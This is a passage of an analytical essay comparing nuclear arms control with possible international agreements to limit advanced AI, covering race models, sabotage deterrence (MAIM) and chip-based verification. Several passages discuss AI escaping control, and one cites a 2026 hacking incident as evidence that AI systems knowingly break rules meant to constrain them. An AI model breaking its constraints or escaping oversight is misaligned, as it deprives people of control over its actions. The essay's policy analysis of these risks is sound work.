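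The 1979 case is fairly good evidence for management, because the Americans had a second, independent source of information and used it as intended. Petrov's case is more worrying, because he was partly guessing, and another officer might have passed the warning on to a government that was already half expecting an attack. Petrov did not have the power to launch anything, though, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation.

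Agreements can reduce this kind of danger without removing any warheads. Some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the two governments agreed in 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of accidents that might start a war. The INF Treaty did more for safety than the number of missiles it abolished would suggest, because it eliminated the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Without them, Soviet officers had more time to find out whether a warning was false.

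It is hard to tell from the long peace alone how dangerous the period was. Someone might think it equally likely that the chance of nuclear war has been 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent a year since the Soviet Union's first test 77 years ago. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is about 93 per cent at the lower rate and 21 per cent at the higher one. Since there has been no nuclear war, this person should apparently raise the probability that the lower rate is correct from 50 per cent to about 81 per cent.

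If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, however, anyone alive to ask the question will find that there has been no war, whichever rate is correct. On one way of reasoning, which philosophers dispute, the long peace is then no evidence at all, and the person should stay at 50 per cent. But a nuclear war would probably have left many survivors, who would have known about it. If it had killed half of the people who would otherwise be asking, the same reasoning gives about 73 per cent. This survivorship problem therefore weakens the evidence from the long peace but does not eliminate it.

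Survivors can count near misses, which helps in estimating the risk of nuclear war. A high count suggests that nuclear warning and control systems often fail, but each near miss also shows that something stopped the failure from spreading. Some of those safeguards depended on the situation. Officers are more likely to doubt a warning on a quiet day than in the middle of a crisis, so false alarms at quiet times are weak evidence of how they would have responded to one during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

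Neither explanation gives much support to the view that rivals can manage without agreements. If governments handled the danger well, they did so partly through agreements. If they were lucky, the good result does not show that it was wise to risk going without stronger agreements.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Inspections had already stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Vladimir Putin proposed keeping the treaty's main limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined and called for a new arrangement including China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement about what should follow.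 A few Cold War accords on accidents and misunderstandings, including the one from 1971, still apply, but they don't limit anybody's arsenal. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* notes that Russia and the United States had no negotiations on new limits under way either, for the first time since the 1970s.

The end of the limits will test how much they mattered. Both countries can put more warheads on missiles they already have, as they did after SALT. If neither does, the treaty may have mostly recorded what they wanted to do anyway. If both do, the treaty will look more important, though the United States would also be reacting to China's build-up, and Russia to American plans for missile defence.

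The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its 191 members find it increasingly hard to agree. Their latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a joint document, the third failure in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that over four weeks, negotiators removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A dispute over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme then prevented agreement on the remaining text. The United States accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, and Iran's representative pointed out that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked it earlier in the year.

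Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the reluctance of the five recognised nuclear powers to talk seriously about disarmament. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. That may be too gloomy, since the treaty still binds its members after a failed conference. But members without nuclear weapons now have less to show for their restraint, and the next conference is not until 2031.

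Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised to begin a dialogue on nuclear risks. Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no dates or mechanism for that dialogue. Xi called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports that China has rejected three-way arms negotiations since 2019, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Trump will not accept new limits without China. Russia wants the talks to take account of British and French weapons, and VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports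 that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and will no longer disclose its size.

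## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fail?

Critics of the nuclear comparison think AI is too different from a bomb for the history of arms control to be much of a guide. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find the differences more significant than the similarities. Sepasspour (2023) similarly argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI has uses throughout the economy, that much of the research happens outside government, and that progress is fast and hard to predict. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts most of these differences but thinks some Cold War ideas are still worth borrowing.

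Hatz defends the comparison after reviewing 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and kept those that engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, rivalry and deterrence between states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country.

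Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. People can use the vocabulary of nuclear strategy to describe AI rivalry, including how it differs from nuclear rivalry. Failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings. Because governments once seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international authority, people can propose something equally drastic for AI without sounding absurd.

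This finding partly reflects which works Hatz read. The review left out works that discuss the analogy without closely examining a nuclear case, so most of the remaining writers had presumably decided the comparison was worth making. Hatz is surely right that nuclear history is a good source of ideas, but the critics' objections matter more when someone uses it to predict whether rivals will agree on AI, because that prediction depends on how much the differences between nuclear weapons and AI affect the outcome.

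### Products, companies and copies

AI is useful in almost every business, while nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important military use and supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI's military and economic value reinforce each other, giving countries much stronger reasons to develop it than they had for any weapon they have agreed to limit. This makes a broad agreement harder to reach. Countries might still accept a narrow one, since a ban on the most dangerous systems would leave companies free to sell products such as translation software. AI's usefulness also gives negotiators something to offer. One proposal in Hatz's review, "Chips for Peace", would share AI's benefits widely while restricting the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out.

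Most AI developers are private companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, belong to governments, which can promise to scrap them without shareholders' approval. McNamara adds that AI experts' ties to industry may distort their advice, and that a government hoping to lead in AI will hesitate to regulate its own companies. But companies must obey the law where they operate, whereas rival states have no comparable authority over them. The Outer Space Treaty already makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI. Private ownership therefore makes agreement harder mainly when companies have enough influence to block it.

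A more serious difference is that AI models are easier to copy. A country that buys a reactor or centrifuges has to move large objects and train specialists, which other governments may notice. Anyone can download a published AI model, and it costs little to remove its safeguards with some further training. According to Klyman and Piliero, many models only one generation behind the best are free online. An agreement can still limit who trains new models, but it can't recall models that have already been published.

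Safety methods are easy to copy too. The United States shared the technology of its weapon locks with the Soviet Union, and Klyman and Piliero want rivals to share AI safety methods similarly. Sharing more complex nuclear devices was harder because explaining them could reveal secrets about the weapons. An alignment method might likewise reveal how a laboratory trains its models. But once the method was published, any developer could use it without buying or building a special device. Easy copying therefore makes it harder to keep dangerous AI away from people, but it also helps give them the means to make AI safe, if they are willing to use them.

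### No finish line and no Hiroshima

McNamara notes that a working non-proliferation treaty came about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. AI developers may not give governments that long. Nuclear weapons also arrived quickly, with the first test only seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938. But an old bomb could still destroy a city even after better ones were built. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts this with AI, whose value depends on how well it performs compared with its rivals.

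AI competition has no obvious point at which either side has enough capability, and this difference may matter more than speed. Once each superpower could destroy the other, an extra thousand warheads gained it little, so it could give them up without losing much. But a company or an army with slightly better AI may keep its advantage only until its rival's next model.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, but not of AI. A power station does not need bomb-grade uranium, while an AI system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that states negotiated the nuclear line and that the technology did not determine it. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about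 where the line was. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for bombs, so states had to decide how much enrichment to allow.

Röhrlich's reply weakens the objection, since governments could also negotiate lines for AI. But uranium negotiators could argue about an enrichment percentage that inspectors knew how to measure. AI has no comparable scale for danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong. The lack of a measurable line makes agreement harder for now, though perhaps not permanently.

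There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say, as many people do, that the bombing shocked governments into controlling nuclear weapons and that they will not control AI without a similar disaster. Some of the people involved thought the spread of the bomb was unstoppable, and it took more than a decade to create an international nuclear agency. A disaster can make radical proposals respectable without making rivals trust one another. The Baruch Plan, for example, failed less than two years after Hiroshima.

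AI may never cause a shock of that kind. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI's dangers to a nuclear winter, with slow and uncertain effects spreading through society, rather than to a sudden nuclear war. If people lost control of AI, however, the first unmistakable disaster might be too large to recover from, so people would have to learn from smaller failures beforehand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Such evidence may persuade engineers but have little effect on heads of government.

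### A weapon that can act by itself

A nuclear warhead does nothing until somebody launches it or an accident sets it off. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney count this among the conditions that made nuclear deterrence possible, because a state could keep its weapons for years and hope never to use them. But an AI system that can pursue its own goals might escape control without anybody deciding to attack.

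Under a nuclear agreement, governments could let each other keep thousands of warheads and concentrate on preventing their use. If a misaligned AI can do damage while its developers are still testing it, a promise not to use it in war would come too late, so the parties would have to restrain one another from building it. Deterrence also works differently. A government may hold back from war for fear of losing its cities, but a misaligned AI has no cities to lose and may not care whether its builder's cities are destroyed.

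A builder that could lose control of its own AI also has a reason for restraint that the nuclear powers mostly lacked, since they feared their rivals' bombs much more than their own. If losing control of an AI would ruin everyone, even a selfish state might want to stop building it.

Roussel and colleagues use a model of two states to find when this would happen. Each state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its AI completely safe. Suppose the states are equally capable, skill matters much more than luck, and only the winner benefits. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause, but a state that races while the other pauses has about an 82 per cent chance.

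Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a disaster costs both states C. Racing against a rival that pauses is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is 1, this comes to 0.57, which is better than the 0.5 a state gets when both pause. If C is 3, it comes to only 0.33, so the state does better to pause. The model's formulas give these results:

| Cost of a disaster, relative to the value of winning | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
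|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race | Race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause | Pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the third, neither state needs an agreement. If the loser still received 30 per cent of the benefits of a safe victory, the boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a credible promise to share the benefits would make restraint easier.

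Danger to the builder can therefore turn an enforcement problem into a trust problem, or even remove the problem. But this model, like *Racing to the Precipice*, assumes that enough caution makes AI completely safe. If caution can't do that, pausing is worth less.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic about the comparison with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, and failure would bring retaliation that does 100 units of damage. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, success has to be worth at least 100 units to justify the gamble. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, success has to be worth at least 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore discourage a first strike, and a state that waits is safe as long as its rival also waits.

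A state that waits in an AI race has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike to protect it. It loses everything to its rival if the rival's AI is aligned, and shares the catastrophe if it isn't. A larger catastrophe doesn't make waiting alone safer. The model by Roussel and colleagues includes a milder version of this problem, since a state must fear disaster far more to pause while its rival races than to pause when its rival does too. Danger to the builder therefore makes agreement easier, but states still need some assurance about what their rivals will do.

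### Do the rivals believe it?

Self-interest can restrain only a state that believes the danger is real. After 1945, Soviet and American leaders knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but people still disagree about whether AI could escape control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon questions how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. The paper replies that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too.

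Suppose two states both think a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the risk of disaster from racing at 15 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. In the same model, the first state would pause even if its rival raced, while the second would race even if its rival paused. The second would change its mind only if it thought a disaster was about 38 times as bad as winning was good. States can therefore end up in a race without hating each other or disagreeing about how bad a disaster would be.

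This is probably the greatest obstacle to an agreement based on shared fear. Research could reduce it, for instance by showing both governments the same dangerous behaviour in a test that each can repeat. Roussel and colleagues think concern has been rising since 2023, though public concern doesn't necessarily change what a government does.

Governments that regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to bomb a rival's data centres to prevent it, which is one advantage of their doubt. If they became alarmed, they could be more willing to negotiate but also more likely to attack.

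### When nine owners would be too many

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which many people count as a success. An AI agreement that let nine developers build unaligned superintelligence would fail if one such system were enough to cause a catastrophe.

The best estimate of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect shows how different the two standards are. At the rates Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated, if 20 countries were at risk of seeking nuclear weapons, about ten would start within ten years without the treaty and about two would with it. That is a large improvement, but even with the treaty there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 would try.

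An AI treaty that worked as well as nuclear non-proliferation has would reduce the number of dangerous projects but give little assurance that there were none. That would be useful but not adequate, because negotiators could not simply accept a few determined outsiders, as the nuclear powers have largely done with India, Pakistan and Israel. An adequate agreement would be much harder to achieve.

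Two things could weaken this conclusion. Fewer than 20 parties may be able to build the most dangerous systems at first, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power needed. An imperfect treaty may also be enough if aligned AI can stop most misaligned systems.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state could threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI projects instead of persuading every rival to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps covertly at first, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying to build superintelligence.

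Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) borrows from nuclear deterrence, but states threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to inflict a terrible punishment after an attack. MAIM could therefore also prevent a misaligned superintelligence, which nobody could punish afterwards.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM meets them:

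| Nuclear deterrence | The same condition in an AI race |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear line | AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly demands a response |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A state may hide its project, or rivals may misjudge how dangerous it is |
| Each side knows who attacked | An AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would survive an attack by advanced AI |
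| Retaliation almost certainly works | A rival can rebuild its data centres or train its AI elsewhere |
| The weapons stay under control | AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments have not accepted it |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage doesn't have to survive a first strike, because it comes before one, and that a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They expect this research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that it might take only days or weeks.

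They have good answers to the objections about retaliation and attribution, but a weaker answer to the objection about detection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had let the company do more with less computing power. A spy agency that mainly watched for chips and data centres could miss such an advance. It could also mistake a new cloud-computing service for a secret superintelligence project and start a needless conflict.

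The threat may not be credible either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, also argue that a state that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage does the state no further harm, it may as well continue the project, since the saboteurs might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

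MAIM could also become less stable as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but warns that if AI projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states not to protect their AI projects too well, much as the superpowers once agreed to limit their missile defences.

Other strategists draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the systems that AI development depends on more resilient, so that an attack achieves less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both approaches have nuclear precedents, since the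 superpowers left most of their cities undefended but hid many of their missiles in submarines. The analogy is useful in Hatz's sense because it led to both proposals, but it doesn't show whether an AI project is more like the cities, which were left exposed, or the missiles, which were protected.

If MAIM worked, it would replace the need for trust, but only some of the need for coordination. Hendrycks and Khoja say its simplest forms need no treaty, while more stable ones need agreed limits and ways to verify them. Even then, MAIM would only give researchers more time to work on alignment.

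### Germs and gas

Biological weapons resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do in some ways. A contagious germ can multiply and infect the people who made it, and a laboratory that studies one may be developing a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons for everyone, with no privileged group of countries allowed to keep them. Klyman and Piliero suggest it as a model for AI, with stricter rules for riskier laboratories and separate agencies to authorise them and shut them down.

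The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a state may keep developing weapons even when they endanger its own people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which it continued after the accident. However, anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the leak threatened one city rather than the whole country.

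Other governments gave up biological weapons readily. The United States renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* attributes much of the restraint over biological and chemical weapons to their limited military value, since they are unreliable and hard to control. The same restraint would extend to AI only if governments came to see superintelligence as too unreliable to be worth having. McNamara hopes for a taboo like those against chemical and biological weapons, but thinks AI is too broad for people to stigmatise as a whole. People might more easily condemn a particular practice, such as letting AI design its successors unsupervised.

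The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added an international inspectorate, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Even so, Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and Western governments learned the size of the Soviet programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

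## Could an agreement to limit AI be verified?

If a state stops training powerful AI while its rival secretly continues, it loses ground and becomes hardly any safer. It will want a way to check on the rival before agreeing to stop. Checks can provide the assurance a stag hunt requires, and they make it possible to punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, although weak checks require harsher punishment. If inspectors catch only a quarter of the developers who race, the fine of 2 in the earlier example has to rise to 8.

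### When inspectors learn too much

Rivals could in principle verify an agreement by letting each other's inspectors go anywhere at any time, but they almost never do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. An agreement therefore has to give inspectors a good enough chance of catching cheating to deter it, without letting them learn so much that their own government would do better to attack or build up its forces.

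In a simplified version of their model, suppose a cheating state has a 10 per cent chance each month of finishing a decisive weapon. The weapon is worth 100 to the state, a month's work costs 1, and the state loses benefits worth 20 if inspectors catch it or the finished weapon gives it away. A month of cheating gains the state 9 on average before any penalty, so inspectors need about a 39 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If the state had a 20 per cent chance of finishing the weapon each month, inspectors would need about a 94 per cent chance of catching it.

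Suppose inspectors can safely reach 60 per cent, but could do better only by studying the state's defences from the inside. The two sides can then agree to ban the slower weapon but not the faster one. AI would resemble the faster weapon if a secret project could produce a decisive advantage within months. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

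Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft were harder to verify, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could tell what it was doing. Britain resisted inspections, fearing they would reveal how small its stocks of war material had become.

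Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. That is hard to establish, since the United States wanted to remove Saddam anyway, but a state can clearly have reasons to resist inspectors even when it is obeying the rules.

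Better instruments sometimes make an agreement easier to verify. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which revealed much less than opening the missile would have.

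*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows its comparison between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere in between, because they are large and visible but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a spy agency and an army. An inspector checking the size of one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

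### Following the chips

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI focus on computing power, which is much harder to hide than algorithms or data. Large training runs use a lot of electricity, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations a run performs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Developers would first declare which chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to check that the declared runs happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no undeclared data centres existed. Someone could cheat through a gap in any one of these checks, so the system would be only about as reliable as the weakest of them.

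Verification would start with counting the chips. Inspectors could track them from manufacture to destruction by checking a random sample. If a state owns a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 1,000, inspectors have to check about 3,000. Chips sold before the counting began are a bigger problem. Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, by one estimate, and inspectors would have to trace many of them.

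Inspectors could also send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Inspectors would next have to find the data centres. Satellites can photograph a large one and detect its heat, but a state might still hide one underground, underwater or inside another kind of factory. Inspectors would then have to rely on evidence from missing chips, informers or spies. They could also visit declared sites during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

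Checking what a data centre does is harder. A developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result roughly matched the copy saved at the end. They could then test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Power meters would help reveal undeclared work. If the chips used enough electricity for 120 days of training but the developer declared only 90, it would have to account for the other 30. But meters give only an estimate, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 5 per cent could hide the work of 5,000 chips.

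These checks must not reveal the model or its training methods, which may be worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and secure the machines, while the developer would control what left the building. The developer would load its model and data onto the cluster, which would output little more than a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into existing chips, but those tests did not have to withstand a hostile government.

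Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover every step, so a cheat who got past one layer might still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Many chips have such features, but researchers have often broken them |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Needs development, and the strongest version needs redesigned equipment |
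| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the work a developer declares with the work its chips did | Engineers could fit sensors to existing chips, but the methods of analysis are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Governments could set these up quickly |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Governments could set these up quickly |
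| National intelligence | States spy on each other's projects | States already do this |

A determined state could probably evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. The other three rely on people and are available sooner, but a small, loyal team might evade all three. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

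### Would it be harder than checking nuclear weapons?

Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared verifying an agreement to limit AI with checks on the spread of nuclear weapons, the superpowers' arsenals and nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system in each area has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems did fail, for example in Iraq before 1991. The strongest systems' record is encouraging, but it is based on only a few known attempts at serious cheating and leaves out any violations that nobody discovered.

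Baker concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers find affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited system that they can quickly expand. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear agreements also set precedents for dealing with some likely objections, such as a state's reluctance to disclose where its data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

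These preparations may be worth making before anyone is ready to sign a treaty, because the political opportunity for one could be brief. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book by Vaynman, which argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

The International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out inspections on the necessary scale. It conducts about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). An AI agency that covered only the largest data centres might have fewer sites to visit but more to determine at each.

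Ansari is less encouraging about the technology. States could already use some of the 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware that Ansari considers, including physical inspections, electricity monitoring and the records of cloud-computing companies. A treaty between many states would also need chips that measure their own use, reliable proof of how a developer trained a model, and perhaps switches that disable chips. These all still require research, and Ansari expects the most important ones to take six to eight years or more to develop and install widely.

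That may be too late, because these methods depend on a few manufacturers putting the necessary features into nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage could weaken by about 2032, or last until about 2036. These dates come from one researcher's reading of published work, and secret programmes may be further ahead. Devices that can be broken may still be enough if tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find, because even a powerful state could not secretly alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

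### A limit that gets weaker every year

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to do that much work. A developer would need about 32,000 such chips to finish in 90 days, but only about 8,000 to finish in a year, so the limit has to apply to the total number of operations, not just to the size of the data centre.

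If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can get the same result after two years with a ninth of the operations, which about 3,600 chips could perform in 90 days. A run that obeys the limit could then achieve what used to take 9 × 10²⁶ operations, so the parties would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to keep AI from becoming more capable. Inspectors would then have to look for a project so small that a 5 per cent error at a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide it.

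The largest projects are now larger than this example. Baker and colleagues wrote that leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. At the same speed, 200,000 chips can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The table shows how many chips a developer would later need to match each run, including a case in which chips also double in speed every two years.

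| Years later | To match 10²⁶ operations | To match 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations | To match 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations on faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 2,500 | 600 |

Starting with a larger run therefore gains only a year or two. Both rates of improvement are assumptions. Algorithms might improve more slowly if the agreement also restricted large experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research.

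*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. The panel would lower the limit whenever a model used less computing power to match an earlier one on a broad set of tests. If a developer kept its best algorithms secret, the panel would be working from old figures, so the limit would need a generous safety margin.

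A rule meant to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability has to become stricter, but existing laws may become looser. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the rule is meant to single out the most advanced models, because developers keep using more computing power.

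Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on computing power can work indefinitely. They would use verification to make sure that people understand the newest AI and prepare defences before it spreads. Limiting chip production could give people more time to do this, but it would have major drawbacks.

### When would the agreement end?

Governments might sign the same agreement for different reasons. One might fear losing control of AI, another engineered diseases, and another mass unemployment. They could all accept a limit on training and still disagree about when it had achieved its purpose.

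In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a limit agreed by China and the members of NATO, and asks when they should relax it. Finke found no treaty on weapons or the environment that sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has succeeded. Their exit terms mainly deal with members that want to leave early.

If an agreement expires on a fixed date, nobody can dispute when it ends. But developers could spend the final months preparing for a burst of training, whether or not AI had become any safer. A council of experts could instead decide when the danger had fallen far enough, though a government might reject its judgement, and companies with money at stake would try to influence it. Finke cites a suggestion by Scher and colleagues that the limit should last until experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Coordination would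 then come before alignment, but the agreement might have to last indefinitely if there were no progress on alignment.

Finke recommends a fixed initial period and a new organisation, set up at the start, that would later specify the conditions for safely continuing AI development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The notice period would also give the other members some warning. If the departing member waited until it ended and then trained a model for 90 days, it would finish about seven months after giving notice.

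### What inspectors could miss

The strongest objection to chip-based verification is that developers may not need large data centres. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. The computers training one such model, INTELLECT-1, had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Ansari cites a sceptic who argues that governments would need total control of the world's distributed computing to govern AI through chips.

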